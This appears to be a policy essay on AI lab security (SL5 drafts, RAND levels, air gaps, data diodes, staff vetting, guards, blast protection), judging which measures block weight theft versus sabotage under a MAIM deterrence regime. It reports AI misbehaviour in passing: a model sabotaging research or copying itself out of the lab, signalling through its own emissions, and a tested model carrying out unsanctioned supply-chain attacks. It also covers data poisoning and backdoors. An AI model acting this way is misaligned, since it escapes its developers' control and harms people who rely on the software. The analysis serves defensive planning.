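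Thiergart and colleagues make a cap on the data leaving each weight enclave a central part of their draft, but they leave the threshold open because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers a lab expects. To stay under the cap, they suggest that a lab could discard the long chains of thought reasoning models write inside the enclave and send out only the answer. The lab could also let the model plan experiments inside the enclave and have less capable models carry them out elsewhere.

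Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. The sites would have to exchange enormous amounts of data, and the draft requires anything above the cap to travel on encrypted drives. The approach also depends on models staying large. If a small model became dangerous, its weights might leave undetected in ordinary traffic.

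At least one lab has deployed limits of this sort. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls on outgoing bandwidth among the measures protecting Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic designed these measures to stop thieves who do not work for a state. Anthropic sells access to the model, so the model's total output is presumably far above 3.2 kilobytes a second. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details. The group behind the SL5 draft wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

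An output cap comes about as close as a measure can to stopping only weight theft, and it even leaves room for spying. A 20-kilobyte memo on the progress of a training run gets through in about six seconds. MAIM's proponents should welcome this, because rivals need to know how far a project has come. The drawback for the lab is that its research secrets and source code are also small enough to leak. A cap also prevents the lab from sending backups of the weights to another site over the network, which can slow recovery from a strike.

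### Keys that a lab can lose for good

Some protections work by making the weights easy to lose, which also helps a saboteur, so their verdict is "trade-off". How much they help depends on details that an inspector would have to check.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips in a weight enclave to detect tampering, and mention erasing sensitive data as a possible response. A thief who drilled into a chip that did this would get nothing. But the owner would lose the data too, so the attempted theft would also be a small act of sabotage.

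A saboteur who triggers the erasure does little damage if each chip has its own key and the lab can load the weights onto a replacement. The saboteur would then have to set off the chips one at a time. But if the trigger is something that affects the whole room, such as heat or a loss of power, one person could wipe every machine in it. An inspector would need to know what triggers the erasure, but the lab has a good reason not to say, because a saboteur would need the same information.

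RAND's level 5 rule against backup keys makes the loss of a key permanent, but the lab may not lose its weights immediately. Running machines hold the weights in decrypted form, so a lab that notices the loss in time could save them again under a new key. A saboteur would therefore want to destroy the key and cut the power at the same time. A power cut alone might stop the project for days, but if the key is also gone, the lab may have to retrain the model from scratch.

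Splitting a key between two people makes it harder to steal but easier to destroy, because a thief needs both parts while a saboteur needs to destroy only one. If, for illustration, an attacker had an independent 5% chance of stealing each part and the same chance of destroying each part, theft would succeed 0.25% of the time and sabotage nearly 10%.

The lab can reverse much of this by making three parts, any two of which will work. In this example, the thief's chance rises to about 0.7%, and the saboteur's falls by more than nine-tenths to the same figure. By the test, adding the third part protects only against strikes, and it slightly increases the risk of theft. RAND's rule would presumably forbid it as a form of key recovery.

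Encrypting the links between sites can also help a saboteur. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between facilities. If these devices fail closed, meaning they shut the link when encryption fails rather than send unencrypted data, a saboteur can cut the link by disabling either one. The draft does not specify how much spare equipment a lab should have for this. The damage is limited because each weight enclave sits in a single facility, where training can continue. Staff in other cities would lose their connection, which could delay the research but would be far from disabling the project.

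The last of these measures is to keep fewer copies. From level 3 up, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy of the weights, and that no more than 20 people be able to make one.

Counting copies can mislead an inspector, however. An encrypted copy is nearly useless to a thief without the key, so a lab could store dozens around the country at little extra risk and recover from the loss of any one site. But if every copy depended on a single key, a saboteur could make them all useless by destroying it. To judge whether a rival could still destroy the model, the inspector has to find out how many working keys exist and where the lab keeps them.

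## Air gaps and code checks, which also stop cyber sabotage

Most network security keeps out saboteurs as well as thieves, though output caps hinder only thieves. If two states allowed every digital security measure and argued only about physical fortifications, they would therefore also be allowing defenses against cyber sabotage.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for five barriers of this kind: air gaps, segmented networks, a rule that only approved code may run, hardware inspection, and screening of incoming data. They are meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Each blocks a somewhat different set of cyberattacks, so states that want to keep some cyber sabotage possible have to consider each one separately.

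### Air gaps and segmented networks

An air gap blocks both remote theft and remote sabotage, whether the sabotage quietly degrades a training run or openly stops it. Thiergart and colleagues put the gap around the whole network on which a lab develops, trains and internally uses its models. That network can include several data centers and a city office, joined by encrypted links. The long links may be a weak point, and the draft leaves open whether anyone can secure them against a state. A lab also cannot air-gap a model that it sells over the internet.

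Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts what passes between them. In the draft, the weight enclaves contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights to train, run or study the model. A hacker who gets into a researcher's computer on the wider network must still cross another boundary to reach an enclave. This boundary protects the weights from theft and the training run from tampering, but leaves experiments and code on the wider network exposed to sabotage.

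The amount of sabotage that segmentation blocks depends on what the lab puts inside the boundary. Moving the cooling controls into the enclave would make them much harder to attack but would not make the weights any safer from theft. An inspector could fairly classify that move as protection against strikes only.

The best-known attack on an isolated site is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. The software probably crossed the air gap on removable drives. It then made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares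 the covert sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet.

Stuxnet only had to get into an isolated network, while someone stealing weights would also have to get terabytes out, past any checks on drives and bags. An air gap is therefore probably better protection from theft than from sabotage against a capable state. But Stuxnet took years to prepare and required detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz, and Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards. If a rival needed years to get across a lab's air gap, the lab might finish its project first.

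### Running only approved code

The weight enclave described by Thiergart and colleagues runs only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not write and run code there interactively. An intruder therefore could not run a program to steal or corrupt the weights.

The rule doesn't stop all sabotage. A reviewer might approve a program that contains a hidden fault, or the fault might be in the data. On the wider network, the draft lets labs run unreviewed code in confined environments, mainly so that AI models can run research experiments. A saboteur who interfered with those experiments could waste months of work without touching the weights.

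If two states forbade the approved-code rule and relied on an output cap to stop theft, the cap would still limit what hostile code could send out. But the lab would also have reason to control its code to protect against its own AI models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They consider the defenses against this largely the same as those against hostile states.

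There is some evidence from tests that models behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. An agreement that stopped labs from checking code could therefore make them more likely to lose control of an AI, one of the dangers that would lead a rival to attack.

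### Inspecting hardware and screening data

A component tampered with on its way to the lab could leak encryption keys to a thief, fail early, or introduce errors that ruin a training run. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to test components for counterfeits and tampering, vet the people who develop them, and hold the suppliers' own suppliers to the same rules. An inspector who rejects an altered part stops the attack without having to know its purpose, so hardware inspection blocks covert tampering meant for sabotage as well as for weight theft.

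The draft also recommends using several suppliers where feasible. That would keep parts coming if a rival compromised one supplier, but it gives a thief more companies to infiltrate. This measure therefore looks more like protection against sabotage than against theft.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* urges the US Department of Commerce to map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage operators from buying components from China, citing the risks of both theft and sabotage. The proposal makes sense for a country that wants to keep its lead, but under MAIM it would close a route to sabotage that China has and most criminals and terrorists lack.

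Screening incoming data protects mainly against sabotage. An attacker can plant training data that makes a model unreliable or gives it a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. Thieves can also use hostile data, for instance to trick an AI code reviewer into approving a malicious program, but they usually have easier ways to steal weights.

Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Automated tools there check the data, including images, audio and code. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, and people review all of it or a sample.

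Data screening comes close to "strike only" under the test, but a ban on it would be hard to defend because anyone can put poisoned text on a public website, including people with no interest in the balance of power. Research that AISI published with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggests that poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers, so for now two states could allow screening and still be able to covertly poison each other's data.

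### Links that carry data only one way

A lab that finds a complete air gap too restrictive can use a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it can't send data back through the fiber, whatever software a hacker installs there. An ordinary firewall can also block outgoing traffic, but a hacker who takes control of the firewall can change its rules.

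What the diode prevents depends on which way it points:

| Link to the outside | Can weights leave over it? | Can harmful inputs enter over it? | Can news of the project leave over it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (air gap) | No | No | No |
| Inward only | No | Yes | No |
| Outward only | Yes, at a speed an output cap can limit | No | Yes |
| Both ways | Yes, at a speed an output cap can limit | Yes | Yes |

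*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) describes an AI terminal that receives data by broadcast or through a one-way diode, runs its model entirely on the device and has no return path to any external network. Srinivasan and Vasu have filed a provisional patent application covering parts of the design. A hacker who managed to send the terminal malicious software could not use the incoming link to copy the model, but the software might still damage the model or make it give wrong answers.

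The inward-only link looks attractive to states that want to stop theft but keep cyber sabotage possible. Its drawback is that a saboteur gets no confirmation over the link that an attack has worked, and a government that doesn't know whether it has stopped a project may decide to bomb the site as well.

An outward-only link keeps remote saboteurs out, but anything that leaves could contain pieces of the weights, so the lab needs to cap how much data leaves. A slow link could still carry temperature and power readings, or reports for a foreign inspector.

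A service that answers questions needs traffic in both directions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility for running models after training. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes to control the direction of traffic. The protocols for passing data between the parts are formally verified, which means there is a mathematical proof that the protocols follow their specification.

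Using two one-way links (data diodes) instead of a single two-way connection lets the lab guard the entrance and the exit separately. On an ordinary connection, an intruder sends commands and reads the replies over the same line. With two diodes, questions enter through one and answers leave through the other. A harmful question may still reach the model, but anything it causes the model to release has to pass the checks at the exit, where the lab can keep the equipment simple enough to verify.

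RAND thinks the design could be built now with proven technology, but it is inconvenient to use because the software is fixed and few people can get near the machines, as in Comer and Young's sketch, and connectivity is limited. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit wider use, so it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would especially hamper a research lab, which changes its code constantly.

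The design is meant to protect confidentiality and integrity, so it would stop much covert tampering as well as theft. RAND's summary does not mention availability, and a diode would not stop a rival from cutting the power or bombing the building. A rival could also sabotage the model during training, before the weights reach the secure site. Under MAIM, such a site would matter most if the model inside could already do AI research by itself.

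### What a rival has left

Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to rely mainly on cyber sabotage. They think physical strikes on data centers will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to expand their cyberattack capabilities to keep it that way. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may not be able to tell sabotage from bad luck, which makes a diplomatic crisis less likely.

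If a lab adopts all five barriers and they work, a rival that sees a bid for dominance can no longer use cyberattacks to degrade the training run or shut it down. It also can't steal the weights over the network. Hendrycks and colleagues put weight theft on the same rung as covert sabotage in their sample escalation ladder. Unless the rival has an insider, it must let the project finish or attack it physically.

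Either choice is bad for MAIM, because a threat to bomb is harder to believe than a threat to hack. If the rival is serious, a dispute that might have ended with an unexplained poor training run could start a war. So good network security could undermine deterrence even if no one hardens data centers against physical attack.

MAIM's proponents largely accept this. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to be secure against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders, but call security against a superpower implausible. They warn that trying to achieve it would take years, hurt the country's competitiveness and increase the risk of escalation. They are asking for roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, whereas Thiergart and colleagues are preparing labs for level 5.

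Barnett and Scher (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that a standoff based on threats of sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep models from non-state actors, but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and sabotage each other's projects. They list whether real projects will have that level of security as an open research question. That level also might not stay right for long, since both visibility and the potential for sabotage are hard to predict.

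The condition that states can see each other's progress is probably met at present. According to a report that circulated in the White House, all the new American AI data centers are vulnerable to Chinese espionage (described by Perrigo in TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Labs may also be slow to close the gaps. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues find that keeping out highly capable states could require isolated facilities, compartmentalized supply chains and restrictions on remote work. Some of this might need government support and years of preparation.

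### How cheap intrusion has become

The harder part of the condition may be keeping terrorists and criminals out while leaving states a way in. Doing so depends on states being much better at hacking than everyone else, and AI may be reducing their advantage.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network's designers had not planted a way in. They had worked out the likely threats in advance and put the design through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

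GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's December cyber test in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Earlier in the year, the best result in AISI's tests on small, undefended networks came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which solved one network in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December test by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

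The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The target was an office network, not a weight enclave, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could cross an air gap for $50.

Still, a terrorist group may not have to wait long for similar help. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, open-weight models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could be available by around mid-2027, and users will be able to remove their safeguards.

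A lab would then need stronger network security just to keep out criminals. That might also keep out a rival's hackers, in which case no level of security would meet Barnett and Scher's condition. Labs can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, which would make them harder for any attacker to breach.

States would keep some advantages that don't depend on software, such as the ability to compromise a supplier, intercept a shipment or spend years placing someone inside a lab. A lab that secured its network thoroughly but inspected its hardware only lightly would keep out most thieves but leave a rival state a way in. The rival could then steal the weights as well as sabotage them, which Hendrycks and colleagues might tolerate but most labs would not.

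### Ways to keep an option short of bombing

A lab could protect the machines that hold the weights but leave the computers that control power and cooling on a separate, ordinary network. The SL5 draft seems to permit this, because it allows parts of a facility to sit outside the protected area if they have no network path to the protected information. If the cooling system needs temperature readings from inside, an outward-only link can supply them. A hacker who took over the cooling controls could then stop the project but would get no closer to the weights.

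This would preserve open cyberattack as a step between quiet tampering and missiles, but it has drawbacks. The victim will recognize the attack rather than blame bad luck. The outage may last only days if the chips shut down before they overheat and staff can run the cooling by hand. Criminals could attack the same controls for ransom. If the attack reaches a power plant that also serves a city, residents will lose electricity too.

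Agreed inspection could replace some of the spying that strong network security prevents. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system could examine a lab's code and commands on site and report only whether the lab was building a destabilizing model. A human inspector doing the same job might leak the lab's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment.

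Inspection also fits well with theft protection, because inspectors can send out a verdict of a few words under an output cap so low that sending out a copy of the weights would take years. But the host would worry that spies could get in through the inspection equipment, and the visitors would worry that the host had tampered with it. Inspection also only helps a rival detect a bid for dominance, and the rival would still need a way to stop it.

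Joint off-switches are supposed to let rival governments halt each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues mention them only briefly, as a multilateral alternative to sabotage, but they might work like a measure the same paper proposes against chip smuggling. AI chips would need a fresh cryptographic authorization at regular intervals and would stop working without it. If the authorization required signatures from both governments, either could stop the other's project by refusing to sign. The signatures could reach an isolated network through an inward-only link, so the switch would not create a way to copy the weights.

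Such a switch would be much less violent than a missile, but each government would have to let a rival turn off some of its most valuable computers. Each would also suspect the other of keeping chips without the switch, or of disabling it. An owner has physical access to the chips and plenty of time to find a way to do that. A saboteur who destroyed the signing keys might stop both countries' projects at once.

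Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development around the world. They rate the risk of war as low with such a system and high in a standoff based on sabotage, but they say the system would be difficult to implement. Two governments that trusted each other enough to install a joint off-switch might not need MAIM. Leaving the cooling controls on an ordinary network takes much less trust.

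## Staff vetting, guards and secure rooms

A foreign intelligence service that cannot get into a lab's network can still recruit someone who works there or send someone into the building. Labs can respond with secure rooms, searches, background checks and guards. Secure rooms mostly keep secrets from getting out. Checks on people stop saboteurs as well as thieves, and a strong enough guard force could also fight off a commando raid.

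### Rooms that keep secrets in

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires any machine with network access to the weights to be in a secure room. The draft borrows its rules from US intelligence agencies, which call such a room a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) lists break-ins, undetected entry, leaking signals, and outsiders seeing or overhearing secrets as the dangers a SCIF should protect against, and leaves out bombs and power cuts.

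Many of the building rules serve only secrecy. Thiergart and colleagues forbid windows unless a safety code requires them, and any such windows must be shielded and impossible to open. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure that muffles sound. Under the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but must not be able to understand it.

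Computers also give off faint electrical and radio signals as they work, and a spy can reconstruct some of the data from them. According to RAND, many experts think these signals carry too little data for a thief to ever collect a whole model this way. But an encryption key is tiny, and researchers have extracted keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want radio shielding around the room, and shielded racks inside the weight enclave that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. They also worry that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through its own emissions.

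Soundproofing and shielding are rated "theft only", although a shielded rack would have some protection against an electromagnetic pulse. Metal that keeps radio waves in also keeps them out. The pulse could still burn out unshielded generators and cooling equipment elsewhere on the site.

The Department of Defense considers how to keep a secure room running separately from how to keep it secret. Its planners ask the commander whether the work needs standby generators, a second power supply or spare cooling units, so a room can meet the secrecy rules and still lose power when the grid fails. For large buildings, the department suggests putting the most secret area in the center, on an upper floor or in the basement. A basement offers some protection from bombs, but an owner can't claim that secrecy requires one, because an upper floor is also acceptable.

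### Two packages of rules

Thiergart and colleagues base the choice of secure-room rules on which threat a lab prioritizes. The narrower package covers only theft of weights and encryption keys, while the wider one also covers sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and theft of research secrets.

MAIM needs this separation, which the draft makes for reasons unrelated to any arms agreement. Two states could use the narrower package as a starting point for deciding which protections to permit.

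Negotiators could not ban everything else, though, because the wider package has several aims. Soundproofing, for example, makes most sense as protection for research secrets, since a spy could overhear an idea for a better training method but not terabytes of weights. Banning it would expose those secrets without making sabotage any easier. The draft also doesn't yet specify which rules belong to which package, so negotiators would have to sort them one at a time.

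They would also need a way to check which package a lab had built. Under the draft, a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager can certify its rooms. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A rival government would have even less reason to rely on a lab's own certification.

### Searches, device bans and double doors

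RAND calls for sweeps for unauthorized devices starting at level 3 and a ban on devices near the weights starting at level 4. At level 5, everyone who enters is supervised and staff inspect devices rigorously. One reason for these rules is that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Phones are a risk too, because malware on them can work out a password from the sound of typing.

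Searching people as they leave protects only against theft, since it can find a drive full of weights. Searching them as they enter can find a thief's recording device, but also a saboteur's malicious software or explosives. RAND cites a press report that a mechanic brought the Stuxnet software into Natanz on a USB device.

Two states could in theory let labs search people on the way out but not on the way in. Few labs would agree to this, because a thief could then bring in hardware that defeats confidential computing.

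Thiergart and colleagues also want a small vestibule at every entrance to a secure room, with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person, so that a stranger can't slip in behind an employee. The vestibule counts as stopping both theft and covert tampering, though a team with explosives would get through it fairly quickly.

### Vetting and the two-person rule

Recruiters for a foreign intelligence service rarely say who they work for. According to RAND, they invent an identity and a purpose to suit the employee. They might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a favor would help slow it down. An employee recruited with that story might be as willing to damage a training run as to copy a file.

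Thiergart and colleagues assign every job at a lab to one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. Checks and obligations increase with the level:

| Level | What the lab requires |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, non-disclosure agreement |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
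| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
| 5 | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems, and restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Level 5 staff may enter a secure room without an escort, but everyone else, including level 4 staff and outside technicians, needs a level 5 escort. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

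The two-person rule helps because vetting will miss some people. Suppose 20 people can work with the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of being a foreign spy. The chance of at least one spy is about 18%, but the chance of at least two is under 2%. A competent intelligence service would try to recruit a pair, so labs should also rotate partners.

Debt, a grudge or undisclosed foreign ties could lead someone to theft or sabotage, so background checks cannot distinguish a future thief from a future saboteur. Vetting therefore stops both theft and covert tampering, and no obvious substitute would stop only theft. The two-person rule also stops both, but it works less well against open destruction. A colleague can notice someone copying files over several minutes and raise the alarm, but might not react in time to stop someone with a hammer.

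A lab could still leave a rival a way to sabotage it by strictly vetting only the staff who can reach the weights. The people who maintain the pumps and transformers would get ordinary checks and stay out of the secure rooms. A technician recruited by the rival could then shut down the cooling without getting any closer to the weights. As with cooling controls on an ordinary network, the drawback is that criminals and disgruntled employees could also shut it down.

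### What a private employer cannot check

Thiergart and colleagues call their five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. Their disclosure form imitates the US government's clearance form, but a lab can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully consult. They leave open whether this vetting is enough against a top-priority operation by a major state. They also don't yet have equivalent standards for employees who aren't US citizens.

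State law also makes vetting harder. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and tell the person about their right to request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate. A company that hires a firm to investigate an applicant it suspects of spying therefore risks having to show the applicant its evidence.

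A lab can't avoid the problem by hiring only Americans. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the strictest checks for the few people who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards.

The federal government could do some of the staff vetting. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff and improving the physical security of data centers. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation.

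Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weight theft, thinks changes to employment law may also be necessary. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo points to the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent.

Government help will probably cover sabotage as well as theft. Nevo's plan is meant to protect AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. In NSPM-11, Trump orders national security agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. This order applies to systems in military use, not every training project, but it is the opposite of what MAIM requires. If the military comes to depend on a lab's models, the agencies that vet the lab's staff will have instructions to keep saboteurs out.

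### Detection, delay and response

Locks and walls only slow a determined intruder down. Designers of secure buildings therefore combine alarms that detect the intruder, barriers that cause delay, and guards who respond. As a rule, the delay after the first alarm should be at least as long as the guards' slowest expected response.

The SL5 draft sets two limits for alarm response, five minutes and 15 minutes. The 15-minute limit is for secret material locked in approved containers. Weights on running servers are not locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit presumably applies to them. In that case, the doors and walls have to delay an intruder for more than five minutes.

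Barriers give guards time to respond only if they delay an intruder after the alarm goes off. Suppose guards take five minutes to arrive, and an intruder needs one minute to cut a fence, three to get through an outer wall and four to force an inner door. A sensor on the fence gives the guards eight minutes, so they arrive in time. If the first sensor is just inside the outer wall, they have only four minutes and arrive a minute late. The owner can fix this by installing a stronger door, posting guards closer or, probably most cheaply, putting a sensor farther out.

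The intruder's aim also matters. Suppose a thief at the site with the late sensor needs six minutes to find and remove the right drives and two more to get out. The thief leaves 12 minutes after the alarm, so guards who arrive five minutes after it can still make an arrest at the exit. A saboteur who needs only 30 seconds to set off an explosive finishes four and a half minutes after the alarm, before the guards arrive.

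A site that fears only theft can therefore manage with weaker doors or slower guards than one that also fears sabotage. If an owner insists on keeping intruders away from the machines, an inspector should ask why catching them on the way out would not be enough. The owner could reasonably answer, for example, that a thief might escape with something much smaller than a drive, or might plant a device and leave it behind. Staff would then have to inspect every machine the intruder could have touched.

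### Walls against tools and walls against blast

The standard wall for a secure room is surprisingly light. The Department of Defense describes three layers of five-eighths-inch (16-millimeter) plasterboard on a frame, one on the outside and two on the inside. Rooms with loudspeakers or video calls get a fourth layer. One of the stronger, enhanced versions includes plywood. Vault construction is also an option where officials judge the threat high enough.

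An ordinary saw would get through plasterboard quickly, so these rooms rely on alarms and on the guards and fences around them. Inside the United States, the Intelligence Community allows lighter construction and slower alarm response if a room has these outer layers of security. It also requires a waiver, backed by a documented risk, to build a room that exceeds the standard. An agreement between rivals could borrow that rule and require owners to justify any wall heavier than the standard.

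The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A Design Guidelines for Physical Security of Facilities* (1993) treats any wall as adequate against intruders with a few simple hand tools, because they will go for doors and windows instead. This is one reason not to spend much on walls, though better-equipped intruders call for stronger materials, such as reinforced concrete. The handbook covered protection from forced entry and some weapons, but it only summarized protection from vehicle bombs and referred designers to other sources. The Department of Defense replaced it with *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020).

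Tools and blast are different engineering problems:

| | Wall built to resist tools | Wall built to resist blast |
|---|---|---|
| What it faces | Saws, drills and cutting torches at one spot | Pressure and fragments over a whole side |
| How to judge it | Minutes until a person can climb through | Whether it stays up under a given load |
| What improves it | Layers that each need a different tool, and an alarm | Mass, steel reinforcement, strong joints, and distance from the explosion |

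An inspector can often tell from the drawings which threat the designer had in mind. A sheet of steel behind plasterboard can delay a burglar by several minutes but would do little against a missile. An earth bank that a burglar can climb over can still shield a wall from a nearby explosion.

Thick reinforced concrete is hard to judge because it resists both tools and blast. Soldiers sent to steal weights may blast through a wall, so an owner who fears them has a legitimate reason to use concrete. Under the test for substitutes, the inspector would ask whether an earlier alarm or closer guards could stop those soldiers instead, which would shift the argument from the walls to the guards.

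### Guards who could repel commandos

RAND recommends guards at data centers from level 2 up, with stronger guarding at levels 4 and 5. Two of the theft routes in its report involve force. One is an armed break-in, in which trained attackers overpower or drug the guards. RAND cites a Chicago data center where thieves incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, the fourth break-in there in two years.

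The other route is a military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND considers a takeover fairly easy for a state, but thinks the state would probably suffer enormous harm from retaliation. It also thinks foreign militaries might attack sites with important AI models, as Russia's military attacked a nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

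An owner can therefore truthfully say that guards prevent theft, but that doesn't establish how many guards are justified. A few armed guards can hold off robbers until the police arrive, and they would also stop a pair of saboteurs with a bomb. Stopping commandos would take a much larger force. That force would protect against a sabotage raid as well as theft, because guards at the fence couldn't tell whether the commandos had come to take the weights or blow up the machines, and would fight them either way.

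Such a force is plausible. Nevo proposes that the government own SL5 data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, with the Department of Defense involved in their physical security. Against an invading army, even a large guard force would probably only buy time, but losing the surrounding city would be a more serious problem for the government than losing the weights.

Self-erasing encryption keys could remove most of the case for using a larger guard force to prevent theft. Suppose an alarm at the outer wall triggers the erasure, which takes ten seconds, and the inner door holds for four minutes. The keys would be gone before anyone reached the machines, so the raiders couldn't decrypt the storage. The guards could prevent the theft without defeating the raiders, as long as they had made sure nobody disabled the alarm.

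This works only under several conditions:

- The machines must also clear the decrypted weights from working memory. RAND notes that attackers can freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen to preserve leftover data, though a few minutes' delay at the door would give the data time to fade.
- The trigger has to be automatic, since raiders could hold the staff at gunpoint as the soldiers did in Myanmar.
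- No one on the site may be able to restore the key, even under threat.
- The owner has to accept the cost of a false alarm, which could include losing the model.

Most owners would reject the last condition and keep a spare key elsewhere. The spare would need its own guards, but a small vault is much easier to defend than a data center. The spare would also make the damage from sabotage less lasting.

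If a lab's keys reliably erase themselves, the extra guards needed to repel commandos add little protection against theft, so their verdict is "strike only". Without such keys, the verdict is "both". Current AI chips lack the tamper protection that Thiergart and colleagues want, so for now an owner can honestly argue that the larger force helps prevent theft.

Allowing armed guards would probably weaken MAIM only a little. A commando raid on American or Chinese soil would be an act of war, and it could leave the attacker's soldiers dead or captured on camera. A government willing to take that risk would more likely send a missile, which guards can't stop with rifles but might with anti-aircraft weapons.

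## Underground construction, blast protection, air defense and dispersal

Guards and locked doors can't stop missiles or drones launched from far away. To defend against these, an owner can bury the data center, strengthen the building, shoot the weapons down or spread the project over several sites. These measures make a physical strike less likely to stop the project, but they add little protection against theft, and spreading the project out makes theft easier.

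### Data centers hit in the war with Iran

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

Six months later, the company said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

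These attacks show that drones can do lasting damage to an ordinary data center, in one case without a direct hit. They also show the value of keeping a copy elsewhere. But the targets were cloud data centers, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, so the attacks are not evidence about whether a state would strike to stop an AI project.

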